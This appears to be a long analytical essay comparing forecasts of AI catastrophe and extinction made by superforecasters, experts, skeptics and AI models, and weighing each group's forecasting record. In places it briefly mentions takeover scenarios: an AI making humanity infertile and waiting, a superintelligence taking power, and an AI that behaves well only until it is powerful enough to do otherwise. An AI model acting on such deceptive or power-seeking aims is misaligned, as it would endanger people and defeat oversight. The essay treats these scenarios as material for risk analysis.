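FRI also asked when one of six bad outcomes might happen: the three kinds of extinction, the loss of half the population, and the two worlds with well-being below 4.

| When one of the bad outcomes occurs | Skeptics' median | Concerned median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 20% | 1% |
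| Not in the next thousand years | 70% | 60% |

Subtracting the last row from 100% gives a 30% chance of a bad outcome for the skeptics and 40% for the concerned group. Adding the first three rows gives 39.6% and 39%, so by that method the groups hardly differ. The skeptics' thousand-year figure could therefore reasonably be anywhere from 30% to 40%.

*Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, a 2024 newsletter from 80,000 Hours, takes as its main lesson from these figures that even some skeptics see a real chance of catastrophe in the next thousand years. That is fair, but the two groups were worried about rather different outcomes. In the median forecasts for 2100, extinction makes up about two-thirds of the probability the concerned group gave to bad outcomes and less than 1% of the skeptics' total. More than half of the skeptics' total comes from people using AI to make life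 miserable. FRI did not ask how the risk after 2100 divides among the six outcomes, so the skeptics may have expected extinction to become a larger part of it.

The medians also make the groups look more alike than they were. More than three-quarters of the concerned participants gave less than a 70% chance of avoiding all the bad outcomes, which made them less hopeful than the typical skeptic. The groups overlapped mainly because at least a quarter of the skeptics were as pessimistic as the median concerned participant.

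Some of the agreement is a result of the long period. If one forecaster expects a steady 0.1% risk a year and another expects 0.5%, their totals over 77 years are 7% and 32%, a ratio of more than four. Over a thousand years, the totals are 63% and 99%, a ratio of only 1.6. The totals are closer because no probability can exceed 100%, even though the forecasters' views of AI are no closer than before.

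The skeptics' medians imply a risk of about a tenth of a percentage point a year before 2100, slightly more in the following century, and about a fifth as much after 2200. The concerned group placed about 90% of its total risk before 2100. This difference in timing matters more than the similar totals for someone deciding what to do now, because the skeptics' forecast leaves several generations to study AI and build defences.

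The skeptics were less worried than the concerned group about the period before 2100, but more worried about the centuries after it. If none of the bad outcomes has happened by 2100, the skeptics' figures imply a 24% to 35% chance that one will happen in the next nine centuries, depending on which rows are used, compared with 6% to 8% for the concerned group. The concerned participants probably thought that a world with powerful AI that had survived until 2100 would have learned to control it. Many skeptics thought the dangerous period would not have begun by then.

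It is hard to know how seriously to take these forecasts. A forecaster in 1023 could not have imagined vaccines, steam engines or computers, and people in 2023 may be no better able to imagine the year 3000. Many participants in both groups said they did not claim to know much about such distant events. Two people with almost no idea what will happen might both write 30% or 40% without sharing any belief about AI. The totals are therefore good evidence that neither group could rule out serious harm, but weak evidence that the groups agreed about what AI would eventually do.

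### Why the skeptics waited until 2450

The skeptics' median date for AI to become the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group. Three of the 11 skeptics answered "never", which FRI takes to mean they thought it less than 50% likely ever to happen. Because the group was so small and its answers varied so widely, 2450 is better read as "not for a long time" than as a precise date.

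This delay is surprising because the skeptics gave a 90% chance of powerful AI by 2100. The definition of powerful AI partly explains it, since AI could meet the definition by outperforming people in 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking and still fail at important tasks in the other 5%. The skeptics compared this with self-driving cars, which could handle most ordinary driving long before they could deal with unusual situations.

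They also mentioned Moravec's paradox, the observation that physical skills such as walking and handling objects are often harder for machines than chess or algebra. A brilliant AI without good robots might struggle to gain control of physical resources. Two skeptics said they would expect faster progress if AI could learn from its senses as people do, because they thought the gains from reading text would be limited.

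James said that his view of the danger would be substantially different for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century. He said people would first need time to build a superintelligent AI, which would then need time to acquire bad goals and a long time to kill everyone. Blake added that an AI with no lifespan would have no reason to hurry. It might make humanity infertile and wait, so extinction could begin before 2100 and finish long afterwards.

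Neither group thought AI dominance had to be a disaster. One skeptic wrote that a vastly superintelligent AI would "of course" take power, but expected its values to be at least partly human. The concerned group gave AI an even chance of becoming the main force by 2045 and a 20% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2100. Even if all of those catastrophes occurred in futures where AI became the main force by 2045, 60% of such futures would avoid one.

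### Does a low forecast depend on AGI arriving late?

The XPT's follow-up survey tests more directly how much the low forecasts depended on expecting slow progress. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters who answered it had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%, but put extinction at 1% if AGI arrived by 2070. The AI experts' figures were 2% and 6%.

Each pair of numbers limits how likely the group can think AGI is. The futures in which AGI arrives by 2070 and extinction follows are only part of all the futures with extinction, so:

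chance of AGI by 2070 × chance of extinction if it arrives ≤ overall chance of extinction

For the superforecasters, the highest consistent chance of AGI by 2070 is 0.225% ÷ 1%, or 22.5%. For the experts, it is 2% ÷ 6%, or 33%. FRI asked for this probability directly in the same survey, and both groups' answers were below the limit:

| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Highest consistent chance of AGI by 2070 | 22.5% | 33% |
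| Chance of AGI by 2070 that they gave | 13% | 20% |
| Implied chance of extinction by 2100 if AGI does not arrive by 2070 | 0.11% | 1% |

The last row is calculated from the remaining extinction risk. The superforecasters' 13% chance of AGI, multiplied by a 1% risk of extinction if it arrives, accounts for 0.13 percentage points of their 0.225% extinction risk. The other 0.095 points must come from the 87% of futures without AGI, which gives a 0.11% risk in those futures.

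On these figures, if the superforecasters adopted the experts' 20% chance of AGI by 2070 and changed nothing else, their forecast of extinction would rise from 0.225% to about 0.29%. If they were certain that AGI would arrive by then, it would rise to 1%, still half of the experts' overall 2%. The superforecasters' expectation that AGI will arrive later therefore explains very little of their disagreement with the experts.

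The calculation has a serious weakness. FRI asked about extinction caused by AI in the tournament, but in the follow-up survey it asked about human extinction if AGI arrived, without specifying a cause. Some of the superforecasters' 1% may therefore reflect the risk of extinction from nuclear war or pandemics. If 0.3 percentage points did, the upper limit on the probability they gave to AGI arriving would rise from 22.5% to 32%.

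If participants took the question literally, their answers might not show that they thought AGI raised the risk. In the tournament, the superforecasters' median for extinction from any cause was also 1%, and the median for all the experts was 6%, the same as the AI experts' figure with AGI. Most participants probably understood that the question was about the danger from AGI, but FRI would have to ask again to be sure. The survey also ran from November 2022 to February 2023, so many participants answered it after ChatGPT's release, having made their tournament forecasts before it.

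### When the tournament expected AGI

The XPT had its own questions about when very capable AI would arrive. In one, participants forecast whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed. Another asked for the date of an "advanced AI" that could pass a two-hour Turing test against a determined questioner, answer questions in many fields, solve programming problems of the kind set in job interviews, and learn a difficult Atari game within the equivalent of 100 hours of play. The Forecasting Research Institute reports these medians:

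| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 9% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 46% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 75% | 87% |
| Date of advanced AI (90% range) | 2060 (2035 to 2120) | 2046 (2029 to 2100) |

The superforecasters expected advanced AI by 2060 but gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, largely because the two terms were defined differently. An AI could pass all four tests for advanced AI and still fall well short of the survey's definition of AGI, for example because it could not replace a plumber. The respondents also differed. All 78 superforecasters in the survey estimated the chance of AGI by 2070, but only about 30 superforecasters and five AI experts answered the Bostrom question.

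The groups' forecasts are consistent only if AGI means something considerably more demanding than a system that would satisfy Bostrom. The experts gave a 46% chance that Bostrom would judge AGI to exist by 2050, which is already above their limit of 33% for AGI by 2070. A straight line between the superforecasters' figures for 2050 and 2100 on the same question gives about 42% by 2070, nearly twice their limit. Anyone who believed that figure, and a 1% risk of extinction if AGI arrived, should have put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.42% or more.

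The survey also included an even more demanding standard, a year in which world output rises at least 15% above its previous peak. The superforecasters gave this a 3.8% chance by 2070 and the AI experts 15%. If such growth occurred, the experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at only 3%, half the figure they gave if AGI arrived. Some may have thought, like Stella in the 2023 project, that such growth would show that people had AI under control.

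Another method, which uses a model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, gives a much earlier date. The model estimates when developers could afford enough computing power to train an AI with as much effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. With the superforecasters' forecasts about computing as inputs, it gives about a 35% chance that this happens by 2070, roughly nine times their direct forecast for explosive growth. The two events are not the same. Many XPT teams also doubted that more computing power would be enough without new ideas, and their low forecasts for AGI depended on that doubt as well as on the cost of computers.

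### Low estimates with powerful AI

Doubt that powerful AI will arrive explains little of the skeptics' low estimate of risk in the 2023 project. They gave a 90% chance of powerful AI by 2100 and a 0.12% chance of existential catastrophe. Even if every catastrophe required powerful AI, the risk in a world that had it would be only 0.12% ÷ 90%, or 0.13%. The same calculation for the concerned group, with an 88% chance of powerful AI and a 20% risk, gives 23%. Also leaving out the futures where powerful AI never comes into wide use raises the skeptics' figure to about 0.17%.

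These skeptics therefore had to believe that a world with powerful AI would be very safe until 2100, perhaps partly because they expected such AI to arrive late in the century. The superforecasters' 1% in the XPT survey is several times higher than the skeptics' 0.13%. However, the AGI in that question could also replace physical labour and would have at least thirty years to cause extinction before 2100.

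Forecasters now expect AGI sooner. In LEAP's spring 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median superforecaster gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree by 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming the panel did agree by then, the median superforecaster gave an even chance that it would do so by 2047, which implies about a 40% chance overall of agreement by 2047. The median expert also gave an 80% chance of agreement by 2100 and, assuming that happened, an even chance of agreement by 2050.

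This is far above the 13% by 2070 that superforecasters gave after the XPT, although the new definition is easier to meet because it leaves out physical work. If the XPT's superforecasters had raised their chance of AGI by 2070 to 40% and changed nothing else, their extinction forecast would have doubled to about 0.47%, still less than a quarter of the experts' 2%.

The speed of AI progress seems to matter more than this to LEAP's experts, who put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% in the slow scenario and 10% in the rapid one. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, they put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause at 15% in the rapid scenario. The typical expert attributed two-thirds of the total risk to AI in that scenario and about 30% in the slow one.

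The slow scenario describes AI only as it stands in 2030, and a forecaster could accept it while still expecting AGI in 2045. Even this scenario therefore does not show what experts would expect if AGI never came, and some of the 2% may come from AI that arrives after 2030. In their written explanations, forecasters on both sides agreed that faster progress adds to the danger because it gives governments and the public less time to adapt.

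## Whose forecasting record deserves more weight

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the XPT's questions had known answers, covering nuclear weapons, bioweapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields had been almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could be due to chance. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. In men's height, these gaps would be just over one centimetre and about 13 centimetres.

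Even so, individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. FRI attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Someone who always expects little change would have scored well on such questions, and would probably also give a low forecast of human extinction, without knowing anything about AI. A good overall score is therefore weak support for either a low estimate of AI risk or the high estimate from experts, who scored equally well.

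### How far each group missed on AI

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. FRI reports how likely each group had considered four results that AI went on to achieve:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
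| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

MATH is a set of competition problems for school students, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and QuALITY tests comprehension of long passages. The Olympiad is a yearly contest for the world's best young mathematicians. The superforecasters' median forecast for an AI winning gold there was 2035 and the experts' was 2030, but AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in 2025.

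Each ratio measures how strongly a result favours the experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters'. The four results are not independent, because a better AI model scores higher on all these tests, so a forecaster who underestimates AI on one will usually underestimate it on the others. Multiplying the ratios, which gives about 65, would therefore overstate the evidence. Together, the four results may be little stronger evidence than one, which would put the combined ratio much nearer to 2.5. Someone who began with no preference between the groups should then give a little over a 70% chance that the experts are the better guide to AI progress.

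The Olympiad result also calls for some caution, since FRI could score that question in 2025 only because AI won gold so early. If AI had been slower than everyone expected, the question would still be open and the superforecasters would not yet have received any credit for predicting a later date. Without the Olympiad, the averages are 12% for the superforecasters and 30% for the experts, so most of the experts' advantage remains.

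The experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters about climate technology, and less accurate. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the experts had expected 0.60 million and the superforecasters 0.32 million.

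In both fields, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, but they were closer to the truth only on AI. People who specialise in a technology may tend to expect a lot from it. If so, the experts' better record on AI was partly luck, though AI progressed even faster than they expected.

### Forecasts since the tournament

Most later forecasters also underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared several groups' predictions with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd found that readers would have done well to expect anything these leaders promised within six months to take six to 18 months.

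| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
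| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Todd's own forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's, so the typical forecaster missed by more than the table shows.

One of Todd's explanations is that he expected AI test scores to rise by the same number of points each year, when low scores tend to multiply. A score that rose from 2% to 4% in a year would reach 10% three years later if it kept gaining two points a year, but 32% if it kept doubling. He also expected the faster progress that began in 2024 to slow down again, and it did not.

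Todd's comparison is limited because he chose which forecasts to include, and most of them concern test scores or revenue, which tend to rise together. Some predictions of slow change were also right, such as most forecasters' expectation that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026 may be too high.

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario, was among the more accurate predictions. It describes AI research accelerating very quickly, and in one of its two endings AI wipes out humanity. Its authors estimate that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as they described. Here, people who were very worried about AI also have a good record of predicting its progress, although that record does not test the part of the scenario that worries them.

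Specialist knowledge did little to prevent errors in forecasting AI's progress in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. According to Todd, AI solved one such problem in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. Scott Alexander (2026) adds in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that only months earlier, the best human and AI forecasters had given it a 5% chance of happening in 2026.

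The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel offers a more systematic record, because the same people answer again as AI changes. In April and May 2026, the institute asked panelists to forecast the longest software task that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. Task length was measured by how long a human expert would take. The best AI systems could manage tasks of about an hour and a half at the time. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.

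Forecasters have responded to such surprises by expecting more from AI, and superforecasters have raised their expectations the most. In both 2025 and 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters rated AI's likely effect on society by 2040 on LEAP's ten-level scale. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, reducing the gap between them by about half in nine months. However, 74% of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer.

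On some questions, superforecasters now expect faster AI progress than experts do. Their median year for AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success is 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts, and their median date for AGI is three years earlier than the experts'. In the XPT, superforecasters expected advanced AI 14 years later than experts did. The comparison is loose because the definitions and samples differ. Still, the superforecasters seem to have moved most of the way to the experts' position as evidence came in, so the experts were probably closer to the truth about the speed of AI progress in the XPT.

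### Does underestimating progress discredit a low risk estimate?

The low estimates depended partly on an expectation that AI would improve slowly. The XPT's superforecasters raised their estimates when the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked them to assume AGI by 2070, and FRI found that LEAP's experts also consider rapid progress more dangerous. A forecaster who shares these views should raise her estimate of the risk if she learns that progress is faster than she thought.

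In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the yearly risk that people would cause an epidemic killing 100,000. The median specialist put it at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. The specialists expected AI to reach that level only after 2030, but according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of its study, it had already done so. By their own reasoning, the risk was higher than they had thought, because they had misjudged AI progress rather than biology.

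Errors about AI progress and errors about extinction risk may also have a common cause. Superforecasters usually start from a base rate and adjust it modestly. This works well for elections and prices, but it led them to expect modest gains from AI. The same method produces a tiny probability for human extinction, which has never happened. If the method failed on AI progress, where the outcome is known, it deserves less trust on extinction.

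But the experts also underestimated AI progress, giving the four results in FRI's review an average chance of less than one in four. If underestimating progress is a reason to raise an estimate of risk, the experts should raise theirs too, and the gap between the groups might stay as wide.

The correction may also be fairly small. A forecaster might agree with LEAP's experts that the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid, and for simplicity consider only those two cases. If she gives rapid progress a 10% chance, her overall forecast is 2.8%. If recent events persuade her to raise that chance to 40%, her forecast rises to 5.2%, which is not quite double.

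Some low estimates did not depend on slow AI progress. The skeptics in the 2023 project already expected very powerful AI by 2100, so an AI system winning mathematics prizes does not contradict them. They also expected such AI to change the physical world slowly, and the lack of any large effect on employment so far mildly supports this. But faster progress leaves less time for the precautions they were counting on, so they too have some reason to raise their estimates.

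The superforecasters' poorer record on AI progress weakens their near-term forecasts most. Their 0.03% chance of extinction by 2050 makes most sense if AI remains fairly weak until then, which now looks doubtful. Their forecast for 2100 allowed more time for AI to become powerful, so being wrong by five or ten years about when that happens matters less. The experts' better record on test scores does not show that they were right about the danger for either date, because a person can predict exactly when AI will win a gold medal and still be wrong about whether it will kill people.

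### Predicting other people's forecasts

Since nobody can check the forecasts for 2100 yet, FRI's other measure of skill is reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for predicting what the two groups will answer. On this measure, the skeptics come out ahead. Hadshar compares everyone's median forecasts with those of the top fifth of scorers in each group:

| | All superforecasters (88) | Top-scoring superforecasters (16) | All AI experts (29 or 30) | Top-scoring AI experts (5) |
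|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 0.46% | 5% | 0.5% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 1.82% | 12% | 3% |
| AI extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 0.002% | 1.1% | 0.08% |
| AI extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.088% | 3% | 0.24% |

The top-scoring experts' forecast of extinction by 2100 is less than a tenth of all the experts' forecast and below the median of all the superforecasters. The extinction forecasts of the top scorers in the two groups also differ by a factor of only 2.7, compared with nearly eight for the full groups.

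If people who understand others' views are also better judges of the future, their low forecasts are important evidence for a low estimate. There is some reason to think they are, since Hadshar notes that people who do well at reciprocal scoring also tend to be more accurate on short-range questions. Predicting an opponent's answer takes some understanding of the opponent's reasons, and someone who understands both sides and still gives a low forecast has probably considered more than someone who understands only one.

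The evidence is much thinner than it looks in the table, because the top group has only five experts. Their median of 0.24% is one person's forecast, and replacing one or two of the five could change it a great deal.

The superforecasters' higher scores also came from predicting other superforecasters' answers better than the experts did. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts' answers. Hadshar suggests that this may be because superforecasters are a fairly small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts with each other. Predicting their peers' answers well does not show that those answers are right. The superforecasters still deserve slight credit for predicting the experts as well as the experts predicted one another, although the experts came from several fields and many had probably never met.

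Participants with lower forecasts may also have scored higher simply because of how errors are measured. Suppose two participants each assume that everyone else shares their own view of AI extinction by 2100. One believes 0.1% and the other 15%. The true group medians are 0.38% and 3%, so the first is wrong by 3.2 percentage points in total and the second by 26.6. The low forecaster scores far better, although both only projected their own views. If FRI measured errors as ratios instead of percentage points, the two would do almost equally badly. This could explain part of the pattern but probably not all of it, because people who only projected their own views would have done best with forecasts between the two medians, and the top scorers' forecasts were lower than that.

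Accuracy on the XPT's 38 questions with known results was not linked to low estimates of risk, so these results also fail to support the last step of the argument. Such a link might be expected if people who predict others well tend to be accurate and also tend to give low estimates, but two weak correlations do not guarantee a third. Without that link, reciprocal scores are the only measure of skill in the tournament that favours the skeptics.

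Some accomplished forecasters also think the risk is higher. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) announcement looked at who had stood out in Scott Alexander's 2023 forecasting contest and concluded that the forecasting group Samotsvety, the website Metaculus and possibly the forecaster Peter Wildeford had shown lasting skill. All three gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The commenter admitted that this was a tiny sample and that the people in it moved in similar circles. Both weaknesses also apply to the five experts and 16 superforecasters at the top of FRI's table.

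### How much a very small probability can mean

If AI has not caused extinction by 2100, that will do little to show which group's forecast was better. The superforecasters gave that outcome a 99.62% chance and the experts 97%, a ratio of 1.03. Someone who had considered the groups equally reliable should therefore raise her trust in the superforecasters only from 50% to 50.7%. We have only one civilisation to observe. With a hundred, the difference would be obvious, because about three would die out if the experts were right and probably none or one if the superforecasters were.

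Researchers normally test small probabilities by collecting many similar forecasts, but almost nobody has recorded precise forecasts that look several decades ahead. Hadshar describes the evidence on accuracy that far ahead as limited for both superforecasters and experts. The superforecasters' skill may fade slowly with distance, or it may disappear long before 2100.

One comparison suggests that forecasters handle small probabilities poorly. The XPT's superforecasters gave a median 1.83% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, by 2050. In a later FRI study, a different group of superforecasters gave a median 1% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045. A war that killed 800 million would also pass the lower threshold, so the smaller disaster has to be at least as likely, and the extra five years are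 too short to explain the difference. Although the groups were different, the larger disaster would not have received the higher median forecast if typical superforecasters could answer such questions reliably.

The way researchers ask a question can change forecasts by far more than the difference between the XPT's two groups. In FRI's survey of the public, the forecast of AI extinction fell 600,000-fold when people saw examples of rare events and filled in the blank in "1 in X" instead of giving a percentage. The forecast of extinction from any cause fell from 5% to one in 15 million. FRI changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so the survey cannot show which had the greater effect. Asking for a percentage may make people think of numbers between 1 and 99, while examples such as the one in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying by lightning make much smaller numbers seem normal.

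Answers can vary widely even when the wording of a question stays the same. *Public opinion about existential risk* describes two surveys in which Greenberg asked more than 200 people the same question about extinction. The median answer was 1% in one survey and 0.00001% in the other, a 100,000-fold difference. Greenberg let people choose from 18 probabilities, six of them below 1%. In another survey, by Randle and Eckersley, the lowest choice was 1%, so people who thought the risk was one in a thousand could not say so.

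Superforecasters and experts are probably less susceptible than the public to the effect FRI found, but they would have to be far less susceptible for the XPT's figures to be reliable. Even an effect a hundred-thousandth as large as the one in the public would change a forecast sixfold, which is most of the gap between superforecasters and experts.

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* concludes that forecasts like these are of no use to governments. Some of the people who make them are almost as doubtful. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, reports that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton recently called a 10% chance of doom "not unreasonable" but added that nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate. The first essay is right about precision, since no law should depend on whether the risk is 0.38% or 0.5%. But a government that ignores every estimate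 still has to decide how much to spend on preventing an AI disaster, and any amount it chooses will make sense only if the probability falls within some range.

### Forecasts made by AI models

In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) added AI models to the debate as a new kind of forecaster. Its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) is a public dashboard on which the models estimate the risk of various disasters. Every week, each model searches the web, reads what it finds, and submits new probabilities with a short explanation and a list of its main sources.

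FRI uses the four models with the highest scores on a general index of AI ability, allowing only one from each family of models, and publishes the median of their answers. At launch, the four were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. The Forecasting Research Institute asked them for the chance that AI would be the direct cause of a catastrophe killing at least 10% of humanity, which is very close to the question it had asked people:

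| Chance of AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIRO, September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| XPT AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |

The models' forecasts are close to those of the XPT's AI experts, and more than twice those of LEAP's experts for 2050 and 2100. For a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, the models' forecast was 19%, compared with 20% from the XPT's experts. The models' forecasts put the chance of an AI catastrophe within twelve months at only 0.01%, which implies that the yearly risk will rise more than tenfold before 2030.

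The models probably did not reach these numbers independently, which makes the agreement less impressive. The XPT's results have been online since 2023, and a model that searches for forecasts of AI catastrophe is likely to find them. It may then start from 12% and adjust a little. The four models are also not very independent of each other, since two companies built all of them, largely from the same kinds of text. They still disagreed considerably, with Opus 5 giving 1.5% for 2050 and GPT-6 Astra giving 7.5%.

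The case for taking the AI models' forecasts seriously rests on their performance elsewhere. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs ForecastBench, which scores AI models and people on the same questions. FRI's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that the best AI systems had likely caught up. Alexander adds that AI forecasters match or beat the best people in other contests. Forecasters with that record deserve to be taken seriously on most subjects, and AI models can also answer hundreds of related questions in an afternoon.

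But ForecastBench consists mainly of questions that resolve quickly. A new AI system appears on the preliminary rankings once at least 225 of its questions have resolved, which usually takes about ten days, and on the main rankings after 50 days. AIRO's forecasts for 2100 concern events up to 74 years away. The superforecasters' record on questions that resolve in a year or two was already a weak reason to trust their view of 2100, and the models' record covers even shorter periods.

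Some ForecastBench questions come with a price from a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome. *The copier line* compares each entry's forecasts with the market price available to it. Of 527 entries, 437 did significantly worse than if they had copied the price. This is consistent with FRI's finding, because AI models can match superforecasters while both do worse than the market. But it suggests that the entrants got a good deal of help from the price on these questions. No comparable price exists for an AI catastrophe, because few people would make a bet that pays out only if a tenth of humanity has died.

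AI models, like human forecasters, have kept underestimating AI progress. Alexander calls this progress an anomaly because the same forecasting methods work almost everywhere else. In AIRO's forecasts, the models' estimates of an AI catastrophe by 2030 typically rose by a factor of 1.42 when each model assumed that AI capabilities in March 2027 would be at the top quarter of the range it thought likely. If the models are too cautious about progress, their estimates of risk may therefore be too low.

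That factor is itself uncertain. About a year before AIRO's launch, FRI found that AI models were much worse at conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen if something else happens first. Alexander reports that specialists think newer models have improved but are still behind the best superforecasters. A conditional forecast also does not show causation. For example, AI might be more capable in 2027 because countries are racing to build it, and the race could be the source of the extra danger.

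The forecasts may also be unstable. Harford gives AIRO's estimate for 2050 as less than 5%, compared with 6% at launch. If his figure comes from a later weekly run, the estimate fell by at least a sixth within weeks, even though it covers the next 24 years. Human forecasters also change their minds for poor reasons, but a dashboard makes every small change look significant.

Harford sees more promise in AIRO's forecasts of smaller disasters, which start at a thousand deaths or a billion pounds of damage. The outcomes of some of these forecasts will be known within a few years, so FRI can check whether the models' probabilities were about right. A model that did well would deserve some trust on AI accidents in general. How far that trust should extend to an event that kills 800 million people depends on whether large AI disasters are bigger versions of small ones, as large earthquakes are,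 or have different causes, such as an AI that behaves well only until it is powerful enough to do otherwise. The skeptics mostly expect large disasters to be bigger versions of small ones, while the concerned group fears they will have different causes.
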